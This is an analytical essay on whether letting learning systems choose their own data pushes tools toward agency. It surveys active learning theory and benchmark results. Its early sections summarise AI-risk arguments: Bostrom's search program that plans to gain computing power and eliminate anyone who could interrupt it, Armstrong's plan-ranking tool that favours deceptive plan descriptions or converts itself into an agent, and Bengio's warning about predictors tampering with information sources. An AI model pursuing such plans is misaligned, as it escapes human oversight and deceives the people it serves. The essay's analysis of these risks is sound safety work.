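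YouTube is a better example for Gwern because the software itself was given the longer-term objective. He notes that YouTube replaced a system that predicted the next video with one that used reinforcement learning to account for the later effects of its recommendations. In a 2019 talk, the work's lead author called it YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years and said that the system could "lead the users toward a different state". The system only chose videos, but planning ahead allowed it to change what people would want to watch later, so a narrow range of actions is less reassuring when those actions influence people. However, YouTube made the change to improve recommendations over the long run, and the system did not need to become an agent to learn about its users.

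### Plans that acquire resources

Nick Bostrom described a more dangerous route from tool to agent in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage quoted by Gwern. A programmer specifies what counts as a solution and leaves the software to search for one. If the search is sophisticated enough, the software may begin by planning the search itself, deciding where to look first, what data to gather and how to use the available computing power. Its plan might start with acquiring more computing power and getting rid of anyone who could interrupt it. Bostrom adds that carrying out such a plan could lead to catastrophe.

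Gathering data is only one step in this plan. The danger comes from a system's ability to search through plans of every kind and carry them out. A classifier that selects from a fixed pool could keep improving its choices forever without arriving at such a plan, because the pool contains only examples. More computing power would help a learner, but it would also help with almost any other task, so active learning gives no special reason to expect this behaviour.

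In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong reached a similar conclusion even for a tool that can only recommend plans, because the best plan would probably use the AI itself. The plan need not say so openly. It might turn the tool into an agent as a side effect, or arrange for people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice. Armstrong also pointed out that ranking plans by their chance of success can favour misleading descriptions. If people would reject a plan described honestly but accept it described falsely, the false description makes the plan more likely to succeed.

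One reader objected that a program able to plan its own conversion into an agent must already be one. Armstrong replied that the program could just be ranking plans by quality. That seems right, since ranking a plan and carrying it out are different operations. Another reader suggested telling the tool to propose a plan and stop. Armstrong answered that this would stop the tool but would not limit what the plan contained.

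The most useful exchange was about open-ended goals. A reader argued that only an open-ended goal, such as making as much money as possible, calls for an agent, so people could avoid the problem by giving tools limited tasks. Armstrong thought that writing a properly limited task would mean solving most of the safety problem. The reader replied that he did this every time he used Google Maps. Someone else pointed out that Google had already narrowed the options by hand, presumably without a general AI's help, and that narrowing them safely was the hard part.

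Both sides have a point. People already know how to narrow the options for driving routes, and they can do the same for a pool of emails or a set of chemical mixtures. Narrowing the options becomes difficult when the system is meant to find ones that nobody has thought of. Armstrong's argument applies to tools that search over open-ended plans, whether or not they choose any of their own data.

### Removing one component

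In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a system called Scientist AI, which would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. They describe agency as having three components, each a matter of degree: affordances (the actions open to the system), goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes in the world over others), and intelligence (knowledge and the ability to reason with it). They argue that removing any one of these removes agency, and with it most of the risk of losing control. For example, a completely paralysed person may be highly intelligent and want many things, but cannot act on the world.

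If this is right, choosing data makes a system an agent only if it brings all three components with it. Some data selection is not goal-directed at all. *Active Inference with People* (2026) distinguishes experiments that aim only at knowledge from those that aim at a particular outcome, such as finding the treatment that helps patients most. A spam filter that seeks information has no preference about whether the next message is junk, but a program looking for the strongest alloy does prefer some results to others, even though it cannot change how strong any alloy is.

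Bengio and colleagues set a low bar for goal-directedness. They write that a classifier that simply learns from its observations has no preference, but one that artificially gives one class twice the weight of another does. By that standard, many ordinary spam filters would be slightly goal-directed, since their developers penalise them more for blocking a real message than for letting junk through. These filters can do so little that they are not agents in any worrying sense.

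An aim that is neutral when a system can only watch may stop being neutral when the system can act. Bengio and colleagues warn that a system rewarded for accurate predictions over the long term might try to make the world more predictable. For example, a spam filter with enough influence could raise its accuracy by getting everyone to write the same kind of email. Bengio and colleagues also warn that a system designing experiments might tamper with its sources of information, which they propose to prevent by limiting what it may consider. Their own design restricts both the system's aim and its range of actions.

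Their account also allows for agents built from tools. Someone could repeatedly ask Scientist AI what an agent would do to reach some goal, carry out each answer and feed the results back in. The model would not need a lasting aim to give any of these answers, because the surrounding program would supply one, so removing a component of agency from the model is not enough if its users can put it back.

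### Which features does better learning call for?

A system that chooses data must also carry out its choices to be an agent in Karnofsky's sense. It must also have a wide range of actions, the ability to plan and a lasting aim to be the kind of agent that worries Bostrom and Bengio. The benefits of choosing data give developers a reason to add some of these features, but not all.

A learner needs to adapt to its results because it would otherwise have no basis for choosing its next question. Binary search, for example, would be useless without adaptation. But adaptation is the feature that contributes least to making a system an agent, because a fixed formula can provide it.

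There is a good case for planning when measurements depend on one another and the system can take only a few. But in the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, considering two or three steps gave nearly all of the benefit. Bostrom's example involves planning much further ahead. Longer plans might help in a year of expensive experiments, provided the model behind them is accurate enough.

Learning more sometimes requires new experiments, because old records cannot show how a new mixture of chemicals behaves. But the software does not have to run the experiments itself, since a technician who mixes the same chemicals gets the same data. Letting the software run them saves time and wages. Those savings support Gwern's economic argument, and they bear on learning only if the delay from using a technician reduces how much the system can learn.

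A wider range of actions has a stronger link to learning. A system limited to a list cannot choose anything its developers left off, and in research the most informative experiment may need a new instrument, an unusual material or a program that nobody has written. The learning argument comes closest here to justifying the kind of agent people worry about, but it supports only actions that bring in information. For example, a laboratory could let its software order from an approved catalogue, up to a spending limit, without giving it a bank account.

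Learning has the least need for an aim that persists across tasks. A learner needs to keep its data from one round to the next, but people can store the data in a file and supply a new aim for each task. The main exception is a system whose aim is knowledge itself. Gwern quotes someone's recollection of a panel at which the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber and another speaker said that exploration would follow naturally from rewarding a system for explaining the world better. Such a system would have a reason to keep collecting data after any task ended. A developer who wants a better spam filter or a stronger alloy doesn't need to build such a system.

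## How much can a learner gain by choosing its data?

Gwern's argument depends on data a learner chooses being worth more than data it receives passively. For simple problems, mathematicians can prove how much more by comparing the two kinds of learner on label complexity, which *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) defines as the number of times a learner asks for a label. Depending on the problem, choosing data can cut label complexity from thousands to ten or leave it almost unchanged.

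### Finding a cut-off on a line

Suppose a machine part works at low temperatures and fails above some cut-off. An engineer wants to locate the cut-off to within 1/1000 of the possible range. Each test labels one temperature "works" or "fails".

If the engineer tests at n random temperatures, the cut-off lies between the highest temperature at which the part worked and the lowest at which it failed. Each is on average about 1/n of the range from the cut-off, so the gap between them is about 2/n. Narrowing it to 1/1,000 therefore takes about 2,000 tests. Binary search halves the gap with every test, so ten tests leave a gap of 1/2¹⁰, or 1/1,024.

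The difference grows with the precision required. Narrowing the gap to 1/10,000 takes about 20,000 random tests but only 14 chosen ones. In general, to reach an error of ε, a passive learner needs a number of labels proportional to 1/ε, while an active learner needs a number proportional to log(1/ε). Researchers call this an exponential gain.

A learner can get this gain even if it can only choose among existing examples. Suppose a spam filter has ranked 2,000 messages by score, with all the spam above an unknown cut-off and all the legitimate messages below it. Binary search finds the cut-off with 11 labels. The cut-off determines the remaining labels, so the filter learns as much as a passive learner would from all 2,000.

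### When choosing saves almost nothing

Now suppose the part fails only in one narrow band of temperatures, which could be any of 1,000 equal slots. A test at which the part works rules out one slot but doesn't show whether the band is higher or lower. Testing the slots in order takes about 500 tests on average, and testing at random takes about 1,000. Choosing the tests therefore halves the number needed, compared with a 200-fold reduction for the cut-off.

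Sanjoy Dasgupta drew attention to cases like this in 2005. Ten years later, Hanneke and Yang's *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* introduced the star number, which separates easy problems from hard ones when every label is correct and the learner picks from a pool. Some sets of points can be labeled by one rule so that, for each point, another available rule changes that point's label and no others. The star number is the size of the largest such set. An exponential gain is possible for every distribution of data if and only if the star number is finite.

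The star number is 2 for cut-offs, because moving the cut-off can change a single label only for the nearest point on either side. It is infinite for narrow bands, because if the starting rule is "works everywhere", a narrow enough band can change the label of any one point, however many points there are.

The gain also depends on which points the learner can query. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, consider a plane with a straight border between two classes. If the pool consists of points around a curve such as a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest, so a learner that picks from the pool may have to check them one by one. A learner that can query any point in the plane can search for the border directly, which restores the exponential gain. Narrow bands, however, are just as hard to find when the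 learner can query anywhere.

A learner can gain a great deal by choosing points outside a fixed list, which supports Gwern's view that more choice means better learning. But the only extra action is naming a point, and someone still has to be able to label it. People often could not label the handwriting that Baum and Lang's neural network generated. A laboratory is a better setting because it can usually test any mixture of chemicals that a program names.

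### Finding a good rule without being able to prove it

An active learner can need far fewer labels to find a good rule than to find one and also prove that it is good. Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman drew this distinction in *The True Sample Complexity of Active Learning* (2008), in reply to some researchers who had concluded from results like Dasgupta's that active learning doesn't help with most problems. They argued that the usual analyses counted the labels needed for both finding and proving.

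Suppose the learner doesn't know how wide the band of failing temperatures is, or whether there is one. It tests at random until the part fails, and then runs one binary search for each edge of the band. If the band covers a tenth of the range, the learner needs about 10 random tests to hit it and 11 more to locate each edge to within 1/2,000 of the range. The total is about 32 tests, compared with about 4,000 if every test is random.

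If there is no band, a learner that starts with that assumption is correct before it runs any tests. But to be confident that there is no band as wide as 1/1000 of the range, it would have to test a large share of the 1,000 slots.

Balcan and colleagues proved that active learning eventually beats passive learning for any class of rules with a finite VC dimension, provided the labels contain no errors. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that rules in the class can label in every possible combination. It is 1 for cut-offs, because no cut-off can make the part fail at a low temperature and work at a higher one. As ε shrinks towards zero, the active learner needs an ever smaller fraction of the labels a passive learner needs. *Activized Learning* (2012) shows that any passive algorithm can be converted into an active one with this kind of advantage.

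The word "eventually" weakens the result considerably. If the band covers only 1/1000 of the range, the random stage takes about 1,000 tests, and the learner cannot know this in advance. The eventual gain is also not always exponential. Balcan and colleagues constructed a problem with a VC dimension of 1 in which the number of labels grows at least as fast as 1/√ε, and in variations on it, the growth rate comes arbitrarily close to 1/ε. They describe these problems as contrived.

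A buyer who wants proof that the system is accurate also needs labels. To confirm by random testing, with 95% confidence, that a rule is wrong less than once in 1,000 cases, the buyer needs about 3,000 labelled examples without a single mistake. If the buyer insists on that test, a learner that found the rule with 32 labels has saved far fewer labels than it seemed. Binary search for a cut-off avoids this problem because the gap remaining after the last test proves the rule's accuracy.

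### Noisy labels

All of these results assume correct labels. In practice people mislabel examples, and some questions have no reliable answer. Matti Kääriäinen showed in 2006 that this can remove the exponential gain. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*, explain his argument with a problem that has only one kind of example. Its label is positive with probability 1/2 + ε or 1/2 − ε, and the learner has to decide which. The learner can only ask for that label repeatedly, about 1/ε² times. Telling a coin that lands heads 51% of the time from one that lands heads 49% of the time, with 95% confidence, takes about 6,800 flips.

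Kääriäinen also showed that even without noise, finding the best available rule can still take about 1/ε² labels if the true rule is not among those the learner considers. This can happen with only two candidate rules. If each is right about half the time, deciding which is slightly better takes a large sample, like calling a close election from a poll. Kääriäinen concluded that "exponential savings should not be expected in realistic models of active learning".

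Milder noise reduces the gain less. Suppose each temperature test gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, independently of the others. If the engineer repeats each step of the binary search nine times and takes the majority answer, that answer will be wrong less than once in 1,000 steps. Ten steps then take 90 tests instead of ten, still far fewer than 2,000. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy show that exponential gains persist when the chance of a wrong label stays below one half by a fixed margin and the best possible rule is among the candidates.

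They also avoided both of Kääriäinen's obstacles by letting the finished classifier decline to answer. Each refusal is penalized slightly less than a random guess would be on average. In the coin problem, the classifier can always decline, so it needs no labels. For cut-offs, the number of labels again grows only with the square of log(1/ε), whatever the noise. This is useful only if something else, such as a human expert, can handle the refused cases. A tool that refers its hardest cases to people could therefore get a gain from choosing its data that it would lose if it had to decide every case itself.

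### A gain that is always available

Kääriäinen's result still allowed active learning to reduce the label count by a constant factor in noisy problems. An active learner could achieve such a saving by asking only about cases where candidate rules disagree. Suppose two rules are each wrong in 10% of cases. With yes/no labels, one of them must be wrong wherever they disagree, so they can disagree in at most 20% of cases. Labels from the other cases cannot help decide which rule is better, so a passive learner comparing the two wastes at least four labels in five.

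When there are many candidate rules, nearly every case may be one on which at least two of them disagree. Researchers measure this with the disagreement coefficient, θ. They take all the rules that differ from the best rule on at most a share r of cases, find the share of cases on which at least two of these rules disagree, and divide it by r. The coefficient is the largest value of this ratio for any r above some minimum.

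Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning*, give the standard bounds, which ignore constants and some logarithmic factors:

- **Passive:** d(ν + ε)/ε²
- **Active:** dθ(ln(1/ε) + ν²/ε²)

Here d is the VC dimension, ν is the error rate of the best rule in the class, and ε is how far the learner's error rate may exceed ν. When ε is much smaller than ν, the passive bound is about dν/ε² and the largest term in the active bound is about dθν²/ε², which is θν times the passive bound. If the best rule is wrong 10% of the time, a θ of 10 is enough to remove the gain.

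Researchers did not know whether the θ was unavoidable. Price and Zhou (2023), in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning*, wrote that active learning offers little or no improvement for some classes and distributions. Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning*, then proved that active learning helps for every class of rules when the best rule makes some errors. The leading term of the best possible label count is smaller than the passive count by a factor proportional to ν. In Zhang and Zhou's notation, the leading term becomes dν²/ε², without θ.

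Suppose d is 10, the best rule is wrong 10% of the time, and the learner is allowed to be wrong one percentage point more often. Up to constants, a passive learner needs 10 × 0.1/0.01², or 10,000 labels. The leading term for an active learner is 10 × 0.1²/0.01², or 1,000. Choosing data therefore reduces the leading term about tenfold. If the best rule were wrong 30% of the time, the reduction would be only about threefold.

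Halving ε multiplies both counts by four, so the advantage remains tenfold at any accuracy. In the cut-off problem, by contrast, the advantage grew from 200-fold to about 1,400-fold when the engineer asked for ten times the precision.

*Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) describes the 2025 method as adaptively isolating regions of high variance. It applies a similar idea to passive learning, with a new algorithm that looks for pairs of rules that score almost equally well but disagree in many cases. The labels in those cases are probably noisy, so the algorithm sets them aside and learns them separately to keep them from obscuring the easier cases.

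Hanneke's theorem strengthens Gwern's argument, since the premise that choosing data helps no longer depends on finding a favourable class of rules. But it gives less support to his prediction that the advantage will grow with larger datasets and harder tasks. More data alone would not raise the tenfold ratio. If a task is harder because even the best rule is often wrong, the guaranteed advantage shrinks. Larger models might increase it by capturing patterns that smaller ones miss, which would lower ν, but they cannot remove labellers' mistakes. The theorem covers the worst case, so a learner may gain more on a particular problem.

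### Measuring an experiment in bits

Label complexity counts all the questions a learner needs, but the learner also has to decide which question to ask next. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed scoring an experiment by how much it should reduce uncertainty on average. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which Claude Shannon had introduced a few years earlier. If the possible states of the world have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, their entropy in bits is

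H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

The expected information gain of an experiment x is the entropy beforehand minus the average entropy afterwards:

EIG(x) = H(W) − Σ P(y | x) H(W | y, x),

where W is the unknown state of the world, y is a possible result, and the sum runs over all the results.

Suppose a biologist thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain gene affects how fast a plant grows. A yes/no experiment would give the right answer 90% of the time, whichever is true. The entropy beforehand is 1 bit. After either result the probabilities are 90% and 10%, so the entropy is

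−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

The expected information gain is therefore about 0.53 bits. It would be one bit if the experiment were always right, and zero if it were right only half the time.

The same measure explains why cut-offs are easy to find and narrow bands are hard. Locating one of 1,000 equally likely slots takes log₂ 1,000, or about 9.97 bits. Each step of a binary search for a cut-off yields about one bit, so ten steps are enough. Testing a single slot for a narrow band has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success and yields about 0.011 bits on average. A yes/no answer yields at most one bit on average, so even a highly intelligent learner would need at least ten tests to locate the cut-off reliably. To use fewer, it would have to find questions with more than two possible answers.

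A spam filter that selects messages by uncertainty will keep requesting labels for ambiguous ones, even when its user labels them at random. A filter that selects by expected information gain will stop requesting them if its model treats those labels as random.

### Telling cause from correlation

Experiments can also provide information that no amount of observation would. Suppose two genes, A and B, are each active in half of cells and are in the same state in 90% of cells. A might control B, with B matching A's state 90% of the time, or B might control A in the same way. Both explanations predict that both genes will be active in 45% of cells, both inactive in 45%, and only one active in 10%. If these are the only two explanations, examining any number of additional cells has an expected information gain of zero.

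Suppose a researcher switches A on or off at random. If A controls B, the two will still match 90% of the time. If B controls A, the random switching overrides that control, and they will match only half the time. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, the first trial has an expected information gain of about 0.15 bits. A dozen or so trials will usually make one explanation about 99% likely.

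With more variables, the choice of experiments becomes important. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) works out how many experiments it takes to discover which of N variables directly cause which others. The result assumes that no hidden variable influences two of the measured ones, that causes never run in a loop, that the sample is not biased, and that each experiment includes enough measurements to show which variables are related.

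Randomising a variable shows what it influences but hides what influences it. Three variables can form 25 different causal diagrams. In one example, V₂ causes V₁, and both cause V₃. Observation alone would leave six possible diagrams, because every variable is related to every other. Randomising V₁ shows that it affects V₃ but not V₂, so either V₂ causes V₁ or neither causes the other. Randomising V₂ then shows that it causes V₁, and the two experiments together identify the whole diagram.

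In the worst case, a learner needs N − 1 experiments to identify all the causal relations among N variables if it can randomise only one variable per experiment. If it can randomise any number at once, log₂(N) + 1 experiments are enough, with the logarithm rounded down. For 1,000 variables, that means 10 experiments instead of 999.

For example, with eight variables, A to H, the researcher first randomises A, B, C and D together, then A, B, E and F, then A, C, E and G. For any two variables, at least one of these rounds randomises one but not the other, which tests whether the randomised variable affects the other. A fourth round observes all eight without randomising any, mainly because the first three all randomise A and so cannot show what influences it.

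A researcher needs more experiments if they can randomise only a limited number of variables in each. With 64 variables, they need 7 experiments if they can randomise any number at once, 19 if they can randomise at most eight, and 63 if they can randomise only one.

These savings depend much more on being able to intervene than on choosing each experiment as results come in. A tool could print the whole schedule for eight variables before the first experiment, and a technician could carry it out. Eberhardt and colleagues note that when each experiment randomises one variable, even a strategy that adapts to earlier results needs at least N − 1 experiments in the worst case. In that worst case every pair of variables is directly linked, but a researcher who adapts can finish sooner when many links are missing. Other researchers have studied how to pick the single intervention that should be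 most informative, given what earlier data suggest about the causes.

### Costs outside the label count

Most of these theorems count only the cost of labels. That makes sense for the 2,000 messages if unlabelled messages are almost free. If a message costs one cent to collect and one dollar to label, active learning costs $31 and passive learning costs $2,020. If collecting a message also costs a dollar, the totals are $2,011 and $4,000, so the saving falls from more than 98% to about 50%.

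When a learner has to choose its queries from a pool of unlabelled examples instead of making them up, collecting those examples can become the main burden. In *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, Sharma (2026) counts unlabelled examples separately from labels, for the case where a straight boundary through a known point separates two classes. The learner replaces each query it would have made up with a pool example that lies in nearly the same direction from that point, or with one in nearly the opposite direction, whose label it reverses. If the pool is large enough and the data are sufficiently spread out, the number of labels needed grows only with log(1/ε).

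The pool of unlabelled examples may have to be enormous, however. Even when the data are spread evenly in all directions, the number of examples Sharma's method needs grows exponentially with the number of features. With three or more features, whatever pool size is fixed in advance, the learner will need about 1/ε labels on some distribution, as many as in passive learning. A laboratory that can make exactly the sample it wants does not need such a pool, which is a further advantage of a wider range of actions.

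Finding the best questions can also take an impractical amount of computation. Price and Zhou found an algorithm for choosing labels that works on any problem with a finite list of candidate rules. If the best possible algorithm needs m labels, theirs needs at most about m times the logarithm of the number of candidates, which is a factor of about 14 for a million candidates, ignoring constants. They also proved that doing better in general is NP-hard, so no fast general method can do so unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The theorems also usually apply to learners that see each answer before choosing the next question, which is impossible when a learner has to send its queries in batches.

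Errors in the learner's model may be the hardest problem to notice. Suppose the machine part also fails in a narrow band of low temperatures, covering 1% of the range, but the engineer assumes it has a single cut-off. If the cut-off is at 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, binary search tests at 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and then closer and closer to 0.7. It finds the cut-off correctly but misses the band because it never tests below 0.5. About 20 of the 2,000 random tests would fall in the band.

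## How well has active learning worked in practice?

Letting neural networks choose which examples people label usually improves their accuracy a little over random selection, and sometimes not at all. Researchers mostly measure this by simulation. They take an already labelled dataset, hide the labels, and reveal them only for the examples the network selects. Then they train the same network on an equal number of randomly picked examples and compare the results. Random selection stands in for passive learning, so these studies test Gwern's prediction that a system choosing its own examples will be more accurate with the same number of labels.

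### Early warnings

Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, ran such simulations on classifying short texts, such as film reviews, and on tagging names in news articles and other text. For text classification, they compared three kinds of model and three selection rules on four datasets. The rules beat random choice in 60.9% of cases. At least one rule beat random choice in 75% of the combinations of model, dataset and training-set size, but someone starting a real project has to choose a rule beforehand. One network that sorted questions by subject reached 70.9% accuracy with random examples and 69.0% with the examples it classified with the least confidence. Results were better for name tagging, with small but consistent gains, such as from 77.6 to 79.1 on a 100-point score that penalizes both missed names and false alarms.

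Lowell and colleagues also trained models on data that a different model had picked. Labeled data are expensive, so they often stay in use after a better model has replaced the one that chose them. In text classification, data picked by another model beat random data in only 37.5% of cases. On film reviews, a neural network scored 67.2% after training on random examples and 65.1% after training on examples chosen by a simpler model. A company that selected its data for one classifier could therefore be worse off at the next upgrade than if it had picked examples at random. In name tagging, the gains from active learning persisted after the change of model.

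*Parting with Illusions about Deep Active Learning* (Mittal, Tatarchenko et al., 2019) tested whether choosing which images to label still helps when combined with other ways of coping with few labels, such as data augmentation. Augmentation trains the network on altered versions of the labelled images, such as flipped or cropped ones. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the best selection method beat random choice by 3.2% without augmentation. With augmentation, every method became much more accurate, and the selection methods were within 0.4% of one another.

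Mittal and colleagues also tried semi-supervised learning, in which the network also trains on the unlabelled images by learning to give the same answer for different versions of each one. With this method, 5,000 randomly chosen labels gave almost the same accuracy as 20,000 labels chosen by active learning without it. When the researchers added only 250 labels at a time, no selection method consistently beat random choice, and some did considerably worse. They speculated that selection had made the training images unrepresentative, and that this harm outweighed the benefit of choosing more informative images.

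Active learning should matter most where labels are expensive, so the comparison was repeated on a task in which people trace the outline of every object in a photograph. Labeling each image this way takes about 33 clicks instead of one. The best selection method scored about 1.1 percentage points higher than choosing images at random. When semi-supervised learning was added, no method beat random choice.

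### Augmentation and pretraining compared with selection

The fullest comparison of these techniques comes from Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025), in *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning*. They used three image datasets: CIFAR-10, its 100-class relative CIFAR-100, and SmallLSUN, which has larger pictures of six kinds of scene, such as bridges and restaurants. In every run the network received 500 new labels per round, up to a total of 10,000, 30,000 and 20,000 labels respectively. The researchers repeated each experiment 20 times and scored it by

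AUC = (1/R) Σ Accᵢ,

where R is the number of rounds and Accᵢ is the accuracy on unseen images after round i. This is simply the average accuracy over the whole run. The lift of a technique is the percentage by which it raises this average above that of random selection with ordinary training. If the average were 50%, a lift of 4% would raise it to 52% and a lift of 60% would raise it to 80%.

Active learning alone improved results by 1–4%, while augmentation and pretraining improved them by up to 60% with randomly selected labels. The pretrained networks had first learned general visual features, either from unlabelled pictures or from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Active learning also needed more computing than augmentation because the network had to retrain after every batch of labels, 20 to 60 times in these experiments, whereas with a random sample it can train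 once, after all the labelling is done.

Werner and colleagues then added active learning to the best combination of augmentation and pretraining for each dataset. Several selection methods still beat random choice by a small but statistically significant margin. These included methods that chose images by the network's uncertainty, but methods that selected mainly for variety did not consistently help. No method was clearly the best. Werner and colleagues concluded that active learning is worth adding when a project has already used the other techniques and needs the last few percentage points of accuracy.

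A 1–4% lift in accuracy can be worth a lot of extra labels. Suppose a classifier is wrong 10% of the time, and halving its errors would take four times as many labels. A 1% lift, from 90% accuracy to 90.9%, would then match the effect of about 20% more labels. A 4% lift, to 93.6%, would match the effect of having nearly two and a half times as many. That could justify the effort if an expert has to provide every label. But in these experiments, the larger gains came from techniques that choose which examples to label at random, so a developer who wanted a better image classifier had little reason to begin by letting it choose its data.

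### What practitioners reported

Simulations can't show whether people use active learning or find it worthwhile. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (Romberg, Schröder and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 144 people working in language technology, mostly academics, between December 2024 and January 2025. Of these, 120 had used some computational method to cope with a shortage of labelled data, and 63 of the 120 had used active learning. In a 2009 survey of the field by Tomanek and Olsson, only 20% of respondents had used it to support labelling, but neither sample is known to represent the field well enough to measure a trend.

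The 57 who had used other methods could give several reasons for avoiding active learning:

| Reason | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Too little expertise | 28 |
| Too much work to set up | 21 |
| No suitable labelling software that they knew of | 18 |
| Had never heard of it | 14 |
| Not convinced that it would cut costs | 14 |
| Could not estimate the saving beforehand | 12 |
| Wanted to avoid a biased sample | 10 |

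Respondents who had tried active learning were fairly positive about it, and only one person in the whole survey ruled out using it in future. Among 33 recent projects with human labellers, respondents called 30 successful and said that active learning had been as effective as intended in 22. For 28 of the 33, the respondent would use it again.

These figures probably make active learning look more popular than it is, because Romberg and colleagues emailed personal invitations to 601 people who had written papers on the subject. Leaving out the 33 participants recruited this way reduces the share of users from 53% to 40%, or 36 of 89. The share of non-users who doubted that it would cut costs stays at roughly a quarter. Satisfied users also often can't know whether their projects would have succeeded without active learning, because a team that labels 5,000 documents chosen by a model rarely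 labels another 5,000 at random for comparison.

### Google's advertising classifiers

*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes a system developed at Google, where language models help to identify ads that break its policies. A general language model first labels a large collection of ads as, for example, clickbait or harmless. The system then groups similar ads within each class, finds where the two classes overlap, and picks pairs of very similar ads with different labels. Human experts label those pairs. Some of their labels are used to train the model further and the rest to test it, and the process repeats for five or six rounds.

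Krause and Chang compared models trained on 250 to 450 of these expert-labelled ads with models trained on about 100,000 ads labelled by crowdworkers. Even experts disagree about clickbait, so they scored each model by Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is how often the model and the experts agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

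| Model size and task | About 100,000 crowd labels | 250–450 chosen ads with expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters, easier task | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, harder task | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, easier task | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, harder task | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The larger model improved by 55–65% but remained well below the experts' agreement with one another (0.81 on the easier task and 0.78 on the harder one). The smaller model hardly improved, but matched its earlier scores with a tiny fraction of the labels. Krause and Chang add that larger models in Google's live systems have used up to 10,000 times less data with no loss of quality.

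Selection alone does not explain the improvement, because the labels changed too. The crowdworkers' kappa with the experts was only 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one, so the 100,000 labels contained many mistakes. Krause and Chang report that labels need a kappa above about 0.8 to beat the crowdsourced data reliably. The mix of ads also changed, with about 5% of the crowdsourced examples breaking the policy, compared with about 40% of the chosen ones. The test ads also came from the selection process, so the scores measure performance on confusing ads, which may differ from performance on ordinary ones.

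To isolate the value of selection, Google would have had to pay the same experts to label a few hundred randomly chosen ads. But fewer than 1% of ads in normal traffic are clickbait, so 450 random ads would include at most four or five clickbait ads, too few for a model to learn much from, as in Gwern's example of 99 dogs and one cat. A fairer comparison would be with a random sample balanced by a simple rule, such as taking 40% of it from the ads that the first model had flagged.

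Lüth, Traub and colleagues (2025) made that kind of comparison for three-dimensional medical scans in *nnActive*, training more than 7,500 networks on four datasets. Most of a scan is background, so a random block often contains no organ or tumour. Every active learning method beat plain random choice, but none reliably beat a random method that made sure a fixed share of the blocks contained something of interest. Much of the apparent benefit of letting the network choose therefore came from avoiding empty background, which a person can arrange with one instruction.

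### Benchmarks from 2026

Newer results are just as mixed. One of the more favourable comes from *Stream-Based Active Learning with Cooperative Neural Networks for Data-Efficient Partial Inverse Design* (2026), which studies how to design the channels that car windows slide in. The networks needed 15,000 chosen examples to explain 96% of the variation in the data, compared with 30,000 random ones. With chosen examples they also passed 98%, which they did not do with any random sample of up to 100,000. But the benefit depends on how errors are measured. With about 76,000 chosen examples, the average squared error was 37% lower than with the best random sample, but the average absolute error was 25% higher. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so selection seems to have removed some large errors while making typical predictions slightly worse.

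*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested active learning for training language models on preferences, where each label records which of two answers is better. It chose prompts by the model's uncertainty, then filtered pairs of answers by how far apart their scores were, and found little or no benefit over random selection. Its explanation is that the model already generates varied answers to compare and has learned a lot from pretraining, which leaves selection little to add. The experiments covered one selection method, two datasets and models of up to seven billion parameters, so larger models might behave differently. Still, stronger pretraining could shrink the benefit further, which would count against Gwern's expectation that the advantage of choosing examples will grow as hardware and datasets do.

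Small reported gains also deserve some suspicion. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) reports that accuracy under random selection has differed by as much as 13% between studies using the same dataset and settings, which is several times the lift that Werner and colleagues measured. If a study runs its random baseline only once, an unlucky sample could easily make its selection method look successful. Werner and colleagues ran 20 repetitions, which makes their small lift more credible than many larger ones.

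### Why practice falls short of theory

The 200-fold saving in the cut-off problem relied on correct labels, a known kind of rule and the chance to see each answer before asking the next question. Neural networks that classify photographs or documents have none of these advantages. The network's own uncertainty has to indicate which labels would be useful, because there is no interval to cut in half.

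A network's estimate of its own uncertainty is least reliable at the start, when it has seen few labels and choosing well would save the most. Selecting by uncertainty also misses examples that the network gets wrong with confidence. And when the network selects a batch, the examples it is least sure about may be nearly identical. Ren, Lahrichi and colleagues (2023), in *Does Deep Active Learning Work in the Wild?*, tested eleven selection methods on eight problems from science and engineering, such as predicting the noise from an aircraft wing section. In each round, the method chose 40 examples from a pool of between 80 and 2,560 candidates. With larger pools, methods based on uncertainty tended to pick points close together. Eight of the eleven methods did worse than random choice for at least one combination of problem and pool size.

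The three methods that never did worse all favoured points unlike those already chosen. One of them used only distance, picking the candidate farthest from its nearest labelled neighbour and ignoring the network's predictions and the labels. This learner could have listed all its queries before receiving the first answer, so it gained from a good choice of data without adapting to its results. The approach may not suit every kind of data, since a similar method was among those that failed to beat random choice consistently in Werner and colleagues' image experiments.

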